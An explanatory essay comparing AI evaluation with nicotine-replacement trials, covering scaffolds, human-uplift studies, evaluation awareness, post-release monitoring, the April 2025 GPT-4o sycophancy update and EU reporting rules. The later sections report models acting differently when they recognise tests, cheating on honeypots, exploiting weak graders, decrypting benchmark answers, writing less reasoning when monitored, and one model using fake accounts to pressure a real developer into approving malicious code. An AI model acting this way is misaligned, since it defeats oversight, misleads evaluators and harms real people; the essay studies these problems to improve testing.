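An AI agent's performance depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and feeds results back to it. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show how much a score can depend on the test setup. They read the step-by-step records of 13 models on a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were flawed because the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy, the instructions were ambiguous, or the database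 was wrong.

On average, the agents could reliably complete 20.8% of all the tasks, meaning that they would succeed five times out of five. Without the 25 flawed tasks, which were half the total, the figure was 40.0%, so the agents must have reliably completed fewer than 2% of the flawed ones. The researchers had begun their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the score whether or not they are flawed. But a team at Amazon had independently identified 20 of the same 25 tasks as flawed.

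More ordinary flaws in test set-ups have also hidden what models can do. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test on which performance improved by 10% once researchers installed missing software packages, and a coding test on which better scaffolds added as much as 20%. In another set of cybersecurity tests, agents kept improving as they were allowed to process more text, up to 50 million tokens (short pieces of text). If a developer uses tests like these to rule out a dangerous ability, a poor scaffold gives false reassurance, and users may build a better one after release.

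Test scores can also overstate how well an agent will work for users. Some agents found the answers online, and others copied a fix from a later version of the code they were meant to repair, but a user's new problem may have no existing answer to find or copy.

Even an accurate score may leave out what matters in use. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo completed about the same share of the valid airline tasks, but when simulated customers pressed for something the policy forbade, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Real customers will ask for refunds they aren't owed. The harm depends on the airline's software as well as the model, because an agent that can only recommend a refund does less damage than one that can pay it.

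### People who use models

A model can also perform well by itself and still be of little help to its user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by three doctors. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses.

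| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right action about as often as people with one and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Information was lost at two points. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, much less often than when they read the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out important details, and users supplied more in only seven of those. The larger loss came afterwards, when many users left the right suggestion out of their answers. The models had suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and users were not very good at identifying the correct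 ones.

Simulated patients did not reproduce these problems well. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its results for each scenario had no relationship to those of real people. A developer that tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore overestimate how much it will help and misjudge which cases will cause trouble.

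The comparison with the models alone is somewhat unfair to the users. The models received a complete description in doctors' words, which no real patient can provide. The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone with a real headache may describe it better or take more care over the answer. The data date from autumn 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would help users more or only widen the gap between models alone and models with users. The comparison between the randomised groups is sounder, and on that evidence these three models did not help.

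*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that evaluation should mainly aim to measure this kind of result. It defines a system's utility as how much using the system changes a person's ability to reach a goal, and it proposes that developers measure what people can do with the system and, afterwards, without it. Comparing people before and after use would not be enough, because people also improve with practice. A control group, as in the Oxford study, accounts for that improvement.

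Tests of the model alone can overestimate or underestimate how well people do when they use it, even on the same subject. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's health service on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. The service underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Real patients might do worse because they leave out a symptom, or better because they add one that changes the advice.

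When an ability is dangerous, a model is safer than its test results suggest if users get little out of it. By early 2025, one model had outperformed 94% of virology specialists on written troubleshooting questions in their own fields. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether models also help beginners with practical laboratory work of a kind that could be misused. The 153 participants had eight weeks and access to the internet, and one of the two groups could also use the leading models of the time.

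About four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the full set of core tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group without (p = 0.759). With so few successes, the trial can't exclude a real effect. A rough 95% interval runs from 9 percentage points fewer completions with models to 6 points more. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the group with models did better on 16 of 17 smaller parts of the work, but describes this only as a positive trend.

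The result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters, according to a researcher on the trial, in an account on the website of METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. The researcher took it as evidence that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than benchmark scores had led people to think, but warned that such trials may understate the danger. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% never uploaded a picture, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. People outside the trial could have more time to practise, or better software built around the model.

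The trial also tested beginners, whereas a developer may be more worried about a few skilled and determined people. If one person in 10,000 can use a model to cause a disaster, the average user's failure is not very reassuring. Testing that person's chances would require a trial with experts, which METR's researcher expects to be much harder to run. Timing is a problem too, since four leading models came out while this trial was under way.

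### Where adherence fits

The idea of adherence applies to AI products that come with instructions for making them safer or more helpful. A hospital might be told to have a doctor check every answer, or a company to keep a filter switched on. If staff stop checking or the company turns the filter off to save money, the product loses some of its tested protection, much as a smoker who skips patches loses some of their benefit. A developer can measure the loss by testing the product with and without the precaution, then finding out how many customers take the precaution.

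Most uses of a general-purpose chatbot, however, have no prescribed course. More use isn't necessarily better, either. A smoker who wears the patch for six weeks instead of two is closer to the conditions of the trial, but someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours may be further from those of the safety test. And when the user wants to do harm, poor adherence makes them less dangerous, because someone who gives up after one refusal is less of a threat than someone who learns how the model behaves, finds the right tools and keeps trying.

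## Smokers who guess their treatment and models that recognise a test

A placebo-controlled trial should be blind, meaning that participants don't know whether their patch or gum contains nicotine. In a double-blind trial, the staff who deal with them don't know either. Without blinding, participants would know whether they had the real treatment, and that knowledge could account for some of the difference in quit rates between the groups. AI developers have a related problem when a model recognises a test and behaves differently than it does with real users.

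### Why nicotine is hard to hide

Experienced smokers know what nicotine feels like, and nicotine gum also has a peppery taste that irritates the mouth. A placebo can copy the taste. *Psychological and Pharmacological Influences in Cigarette Smoking Withdrawal* (Gottlieb, Killen and colleagues, 1987) used a pepper-flavoured gum that was almost identical to nicotine gum in flavour, appearance and packaging. But a placebo doesn't supply nicotine, so a smoker who has tried to quit before may notice that the cravings haven't eased.

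Mooney, White and Hatsukami reviewed 73 NRT trials in 2004 to see how well blinding had worked. Only 17 of the trials had checked, and in 12 of those participants identified their treatment more often than chance would predict, as Hall, Gorecki and colleagues (2007) report in *Belief about drug assignment and abstinence in treatment of cigarette smoking*. That could mean that 55% of guesses were right or that 90% were. Only three trials had looked at whether correct guesses affected the results. Nobody knows what participants believed in the 56 trials that didn't check.

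*Seeing through the blind* describes the same problem with another drug, varenicline. In a trial of 175 smokers with major depression, participants' beliefs about their treatment were significantly related to what they were taking.

### Hope and disappointment

Smokers who correctly guess that they have nicotine may try harder because they expect to succeed, while those who correctly guess that they have a placebo may give up because they expect to fail. Both reactions make the product look more effective than it is.

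Customers know they are buying nicotine, so they may get the same encouragement as a trial participant who correctly guesses that they are getting it. But people who quit without a product have no placebo to be disappointed by. If part of a trial's result comes from disappointment in the placebo group, the trial overstates how much better customers will do than people who quit unaided.

Two small experiments separated the effect of believing one had nicotine from the effect of nicotine itself by deceiving some participants. In one, Gottlieb and colleagues told 50 smokers that they had nicotine gum and 59 that they had placebo, regardless of what the gum contained. After a week, 60% of those who thought they had nicotine were abstinent, compared with 39% of those who thought they had placebo. After two weeks, the figures were 44% and 37%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

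Whether the gum actually contained nicotine made no measurable difference in either week. This is weak evidence against nicotine, because a rough 95% interval for its effect at two weeks runs from 25 percentage points worse than placebo to 11 points better. The experiment suggests that belief matters in the first days of an attempt to quit, but that this effect can fade long before the six-month point used in the Cochrane trials.

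Hughes, Gulliver and colleagues (1989) added a third group to this design in *Effect of instructions and nicotine on smoking cessation, withdrawal symptoms and self-administration*. They told some of their 77 smokers that the gum contained nicotine, others that it was a placebo, and the rest nothing, as in an ordinary blind trial. The third group lets researchers measure the effects of hope and disappointment separately.

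The researchers measured smoking in four ways over two weeks. Smokers who thought they had a placebo did significantly worse than the uninformed group on two measures. Those who thought they had nicotine did better than that group on only one, and that result was marginal. Disappointment therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as hope, although another analysis of the same data found that both affected complete abstinence.

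Nicotine itself also helped in this experiment, but for complete abstinence it made a clear difference only among smokers who had no information about their gum. Among those who believed they had nicotine, the group most like customers in a shop, the real gum was not measurably better than the placebo. That result would be important in a larger and longer study, but here the six combinations of gum and information averaged only 13 smokers each.

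Dar, Stronguin and Etter found a longer-lasting relationship in a 2005 trial of NRT for people who wanted to smoke less. After six months, participants who believed they had received nicotine had cut down more, regardless of what they had received. Hall and colleagues point out that this trial relied on participants' own counts of their cigarettes, and belief may influence those counts more easily than the results of a chemical test.

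### How much guessing could explain

Hall and colleagues studied two trials of nortriptyline, an antidepressant that also helps people stop smoking. About a year after the trials began, 262 participants guessed which treatment they had taken. The drug can cause a dry mouth and blurred vision, and 86% of the people who took it guessed correctly. But 54% of the placebo group also thought they had taken the drug.

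Suppose participants in a nicotine trial guess equally well, nicotine itself has no effect, and believing they received nicotine doubles their chance of quitting from 10% to 20%. The quit rate is then 18.6% in the nicotine group and 15.4% in the placebo group, a risk ratio of 1.2. To produce the Cochrane risk ratio of 1.55, this belief would have to make people about 27 times as likely to quit. Even if nobody could quit without the belief, the ratio would reach only 86/54, or about 1.6.

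Broken blinding could therefore exaggerate the benefit of NRT, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. The main uncertainty is whether participants in NRT trials guess their treatment more accurately than this. They may also be more certain of their guesses, and a smoker who is sure of having a placebo may be more discouraged than one who only suspects it.

Belief and success can also be related because success changes the guess. A smoker who has quit may conclude that the patch contained nicotine. *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression* reports a drug trial in which researchers asked participants why they had guessed drug or placebo. Of the 26 people who correctly guessed placebo, 20 mentioned that they had not improved, and 11 of the 18 who correctly guessed the drug mentioned that they had.

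If smokers guess their treatment partly from whether they quit, belief can appear to affect quitting when it has no effect. Suppose 10% of a placebo group quit, and 80% of the quitters but only 40% of the others decide afterwards that they had the real patch. The quit rate is then 18% among people who believe they had nicotine and 3.6% among those who don't. Belief seems to make people five times as likely to quit, although everyone formed their belief after the outcome. Adjusting a trial's results for such guesses could remove part of a real benefit from the estimate.

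However, success at quitting can't explain very accurate guessing. If 17% quit on NRT and 10% on placebo, and everyone guesses based only on whether they quit, 53.5% of guesses will be right. Participants who do much better than that must have noticed something else, such as a side effect or weaker cravings. Weaker cravings are an awkward case because they reveal the treatment and are also part of how it works.

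The nortriptyline data fit neither explanation very well. Among people who took the drug, those who were still smoking at the end of the 12-week treatment were more likely to think they had been on placebo. They may have judged the drug by their results, as Hall and colleagues suggest, but the placebo group showed no such relationship. Beliefs were also unrelated to abstinence at the final interview. Hall and colleagues call their study suggestive at best and recommend asking participants at least twice. An early guess, before anyone has had time to succeed or fail, would be especially useful.

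### Three measures of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measures it in three ways, using real conversations with GPT-5.2 and the same model's responses in standard tests.

- **Detection when asked.** A separate copy of the model reads a whole transcript and classifies it as a test or a real conversation.
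- **Unprompted recognition.** A monitor checks whether the model's written reasoning says that it is in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.
- **Metagaming.** A monitor looks for reasoning about the oversight process, such as who or what is judging the answer.

| Measure | In tests | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detection when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
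| Unprompted recognition | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 61.9% to 76.0% (alignment tests) | 0.12% |

The ranges cover different groups of tests, and the model detected tests almost perfectly in every group, including private tests, ordinary mathematics questions and long coding tasks. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork, so some of these mistakes are understandable.

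*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) had reached a similar conclusion, and OpenAI's detection measure follows the one in that paper. But a model's ability to identify tests when asked shows only that the tests contain clues. GPT-5.2 could identify almost every alignment test when asked, yet at most about a quarter of its reasoning in those tests mentioned being tested. In the rest, it may not have considered the possibility, or it may have recognised the test without saying so in its reasoning.

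Newer models appear to recognise tests more often. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that AISI published in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with GPT-5.2's 1.2% to 26.8%, because the tests were different and considering a possibility is weaker evidence of recognition than concluding that it is true.

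How often a model mentions being tested can also change for other reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated audit. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and changes in how they were phrased, rather than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

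The opposite error, in which a model recognises a test but writes nothing about it, may be more serious. In AISI's tests, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. OpenAI has found that its agents write much less reasoning when told about a monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

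Researchers can look inside the model instead. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and had a judge score each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs that the model recognised a test are connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

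### Whether recognition changes behaviour

If a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, its test results are still a good guide to how it behaves with users. Cheema calls this evaluation invariance and complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how far Mythos 5.2 departs from it. The 43% figure implies that awareness influenced many choices, but does not show whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

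Sorting transcripts by whether the model mentions a test would not settle this, for much the same reason that smokers' guesses are hard to interpret. An extreme scenario may make a model both suspicious and more likely to refuse, even if the suspicion doesn't affect whether it refuses. Researchers need to change the model's awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

Schoen and colleagues (2025) studied evaluation awareness in models trained not to scheme, that is, not to secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend. The training taught the models to reason about written rules before acting. According to the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier*, scheming fell substantially, but some covert actions remained, and part of the improvement came from evaluation awareness. A developer who looked only at the fall in scheming would therefore have overestimated the training's effect.

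Anthropic tried a more direct method with Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model then cooperated more with misuse and became more deceptive. In *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov describes the changes as consistent but not dramatic. This is better evidence of cause than comparing transcripts. But altering a model's internal activity could itself make the model behave worse, so a fair test would also suppress some unrelated activity for comparison.

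Adding a sentence to the prompt is simpler, and resembles what Hughes and colleagues did when they told smokers which gum they had. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task that tempts a model to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
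|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected Fable 5.1 but cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths. Without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated 40% less often than Fable 5.1, and with it, 87% less often. Giving two models the same test therefore doesn't cancel the effect of awareness if awareness changes one model's behaviour more than the other's.

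Even the 34% may underestimate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat if it didn't suspect a test, since it could have recognised the honeypot without being told. On a wider set of honeypots it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it still exploited the flaws in an ordinary coding task, and peralice's impression is that the two models lie and exploit weak graders about equally often. The work took only a couple of days. The large effect comes from one task and one very obvious hint that peralice chose as the most telling, so other hints may have smaller effects.

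### When a model behaves worse because it suspects a test

These experiments suggest that recognising a test usually makes a model look safer than it is. But a model may take more risks if it treats the people and systems around it as unreal.

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

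If that belief caused the attack, a model that correctly recognises a simulation might behave worse there than in ordinary use, and the test would overstate the danger. But Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so its reasoning may have been an excuse rather than the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real. The incident supports this advice, because the developer was real.

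AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested in this investigation. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being tested. The two explanations predict the same test results but different behaviour in use, so repeating the test can't show which is right.

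Awareness of being tested can also distort tests of ability. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find and decrypt the answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. That could make a model look more capable than it is. A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

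### A guess about treatment and a change in conduct

Smokers who guess their treatment are only partly comparable to models that recognise a test. A smoker who guesses correctly and quits has still quit, so the trial's error is at worst to attribute to nicotine an effect of the smoker's hope. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test has also really behaved well, but that is little help to users if it stops once the test is over.

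The possible error is also larger for AI. In the nortriptyline trials, 86% of one group and 54% of the other believed they were taking the drug, and the size of that difference limits how much belief can distort the result. The difference was larger for GPT-5.2, which classed nearly all tests but only about one in 20 real conversations as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 90% of test cases and 5% of real conversations. It will then misbehave in 1.4% of test cases and 4.8% of real conversations.

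A patient who takes tablets more reliably because a researcher will count them is a closer medical parallel to a model that recognises a test. Blinding doesn't prevent this, because the patient still knows about the trial. The Canadian researchers who posted nicotine patches avoided the problem by not telling either group about the trial. AI developers can do something similar by replaying real conversations. When GPT-5.2 responded to replayed conversations in OpenAI's study, all three measures of its awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use.

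Replays are less useful for rare and extreme situations, which testers usually have to invent. A scenario in which a model discovers a crime or gets a chance to escape its developer's control may look like a test however carefully testers write it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research doubted it could learn much about the alignment of early versions of Opus 4.6 without substantial further experiments, because the models were so aware of being tested.

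For such scenarios, a developer could randomly vary what the model has reason to believe, as in the gum experiments. It could run each scenario in three versions: as written, with an added line identifying it as a test, and with the model's internal signs of awareness suppressed. It could then publish the misbehaviour rate for each version. Similar rates would be some evidence that the model behaves consistently. If the rate rises when the signs are suppressed, the higher rate is probably the safer one to plan for.

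## Changes after release and how they are detected

A test measures a product and its users at one time, so an accurate result can still mislead people a year later. Nicotine patches stay the same, but people who quit with them may go back to smoking. An AI developer may also change the product, and users may find new uses for it.

### Relapse after the first year

Most NRT trials stop counting after 6 to 12 months. Twelve placebo-controlled trials, with 4,792 participants, continued for between two and eight years (4.3 on average). Their pooled results are as follows, with the NRT quit rates calculated from the odds ratios:

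| | After one year | At the final follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Abstinent on placebo | 12.3% | 8.6% |
| Abstinent on NRT | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 2.13 (1.68 to 2.69) | 1.99 (1.50 to 2.64) |
| Difference | 10.7 points | 7.2 points |

About 30% of the people who were abstinent at one year relapsed later, at a similar rate in the treatment and control groups. The odds ratio therefore hardly changed, but the number of extra quitters fell by about a third. Relapse was no more common in trials with longer follow-up, so most late relapses probably happen within a year or two, and the benefit that remains after that may be permanent.

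The small trials in this group had better results than the large ones. Correcting for trials that may have gone unpublished lowers the final odds ratio to 1.57, which would leave a gain of about 4.3 points, though the correction may be too large.

Late relapse is a further loss of benefit that most trials and surveys both miss. It doesn't explain why surveys found less benefit than trials, since the surveys mostly asked about quit attempts within the past year. All 12 trials took place in clinical settings, so it is unclear whether people who use NRT without support lose the same share of the benefit to late relapse. *Long-term effectiveness of mailed nicotine replacement therapy* sets out a plan to find out by surveying participants in the Canadian trial of mailed patches five years after they enrolled.

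### How an AI product changes

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the following year it kept the model's name but released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each involving new training. A safety test run at launch therefore evaluated a model that people were no longer using.

A developer can also change the system around a model without changing the model itself, for example by adding a memory of past conversations or access to a user's email. People may also start using the same product differently. In 2025 OpenAI said that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less often a year earlier.

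A medical AI model can become less accurate without being updated. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen to models that predict or diagnose disease. A hospital may start treating different patients or buy a new scanner, a disease may become more common, or a new guideline may change what counts as a correct answer.

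Some users also look for ways past a model's safeguards and share what works, so failures can become more common even if the model hasn't changed. Repeating the original test won't reveal this, because it includes only the methods testers knew at the time. Smokers have no reason to make a nicotine patch fail, so NRT has no equivalent problem. Antibiotics are a closer comparison, since bacteria can become resistant to a drug that worked well in its trials.

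### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In reinforcement learning, reward signals score a model's responses, and training makes the highly scored kinds more likely. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes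 prefer a response that agrees with them.

OpenAI had checked the combined model in several ways before releasing it:

- **Offline tests**, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those on behaviour.
- **Safety tests** mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while and its own rules for the model discouraged it.
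- **A/B tests** gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and use of the product. These users seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unease, and it released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

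OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

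A larger A/B test would probably have produced the same wrong result with more statistical confidence, because it measured success by users' approval, and the model's fault was tailoring its answers to win that approval. This is a bit like judging a nicotine patch by how much smokers enjoy wearing it. The fault was present on the day of release, so a test for sycophancy could have found it. The episode is therefore better evidence of a gap in the tests than of a model that changed after passing them. But it shows why developers should test each update as a new product, even when they expect the change to be subtle.

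OpenAI published no rate of sycophantic responses from before or after the release, so outsiders can't calculate the gap. It changed its process so that problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the only evidence is testers' judgment. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try some models early. These volunteers could find faults that staff miss, but they may differ from most of the chatbot's users, much as trial volunteers differ from most smokers.

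### How problems are found

Medicine and AI use different methods to detect problems after release, and each method is suited to a different kind of problem.

| Method | What it can detect | How fast | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of harm | Rare, striking events | Days to years | Harm that nobody notices or connects with the product |
| Pragmatic trials | Changes in common outcomes, such as quitting | Months to years | Rare harm |
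| Staged release | Common faults, before everyone has the product | Hours to weeks | Rare or slow harm |
| Monitoring of real traffic | Known kinds of misbehaviour | Hours to weeks, if common | Consequences outside the conversation |
| Random assignment to versions | The effect of a particular change | Days to months | Outcomes that nobody measures |

In adverse-event reporting, doctors, patients and manufacturers tell a regulator about harm that a drug may have caused. The regulator often doesn't know exactly how many people took the drug, but it can compare the kinds of harm reported for different drugs. If 4% of reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs, the regulator has a reason to investigate. An AI regulator could make the same comparison between models, although publicity can distort it.

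Reports of harm are a poor way to detect a loss of benefit, because someone who starts smoking again is unlikely to report it as a side effect of the patch. A pragmatic trial can detect the loss because it compares quit rates between groups, but it is usually too small to find rare side effects.

### What happened with AI medical devices

AI medical devices fall under a reporting system like the one for medicines. In the United States, manufacturers must report certain problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and health professionals may report them too. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the reports in the FDA's database for devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the information was missing, and some was inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports also left out some of the main risks of AI, such as training data that doesn't represent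 the patients.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 43 (4.8%) were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. That median may be too low, because some of the newer devices could still be recalled.

For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the researchers found no matching report in the FDA database or in the safety notices of 18 European countries, though they may have missed some because they matched records by product and company name. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also found slightly more devices with a recall (5.8%) than with a reported adverse event (5.2%). Manufacturers therefore probably find many faults without such reports.

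Some of these recalls were not about AI. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. Among the recalled devices, the most frequently reported problems concerned how people used the device, and a test of the software alone would probably miss these.

Better evidence before release may reduce later problems, but the data are weak. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated the one-year risk for a typical device with no reported problems at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals overlapped widely.

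Few manufacturers seem to have a plan for finding problems themselves. According to Dolin and colleagues, an October 2024 review by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a post-deployment surveillance plan. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have had plans they didn't publish. Trials are even rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counted only 34 devices with registered trials.

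Dolin and colleagues propose replacing occasional manual checks with statistical tests. A hospital would first test whether its patients or their data had changed since it introduced the model. If they had, it would test whether the model's performance had fallen by more than a preset amount. The second test needs cases with a known correct answer, which can be slow and expensive to get. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%, a hospital would need roughly 1,800 such cases from before the change and another 1,800 from after it.

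An average can also hide a serious failure. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% for a tenth of the patients and stays the same for everyone else, overall accuracy falls by only three points.

### Watching a chatbot after release

A chatbot's developer can usually find common problems much faster than a device manufacturer can, because it may have millions of conversations to examine within a day. Rare problems are much harder to find. Suppose a developer grades 100,000 conversations a week, and an update doubles the number containing a certain kind of misbehaviour from 20 to 40. Comparing the week before the update with the week after gives the developer roughly a 70% chance of detecting the change. If the rate instead doubles from one to two per million, the developer needs 20 million conversations from each version for the same chance, which would take nearly four years per version at 100,000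 a week. Misbehaviour rates also vary from week to week without an update, which makes real changes harder to recognise.

Monitoring can miss harm even if it covers every conversation. A log may record that a model encouraged someone to leave their job, but not whether they did or how it turned out. An automated grader also finds mainly what the developer specified.

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and waits before giving it to more. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day, one in a million causes harm, and the developer needs five days to find and remove the fault. A full release would cause 500 cases of harm, whereas a release to 1% of users would cause five. But five cases are much easier to overlook than 500, so the developer might conclude that the version is safe and release it to everyone. Waiting longer helps only if the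 developer is measuring the right things. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, and the group's approval made the company more confident in the update.

An experiment that randomly assigns users to versions may need to run for months to detect slow effects, such as growing emotional dependence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a model update during a trial can undermine the result and advises researchers to keep the same version throughout. But with five major updates a year, a six-month trial would probably end two or three versions behind the current product. The result could still be useful if the developer knows what has changed since, but it would not be a direct test of the model people are using.

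### Legal duties to monitor and report

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Most such measures are voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues, but a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, these companies must send the EU's AI Office a safety report before releasing a model and update the report as the risks change.

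Companies that sign the code must also look for serious incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other developers a clear way to report them. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). Companies have two days to report that a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

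These deadlines are of little use if the company no longer has the evidence. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that warning signs of an incident are often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of it, so the Commission wants companies to keep records continuously. In *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, Latham & Watkins says the code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear, which gives companies some choice over what to report.

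The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of them. An online guide to the changes, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the new dates:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
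| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

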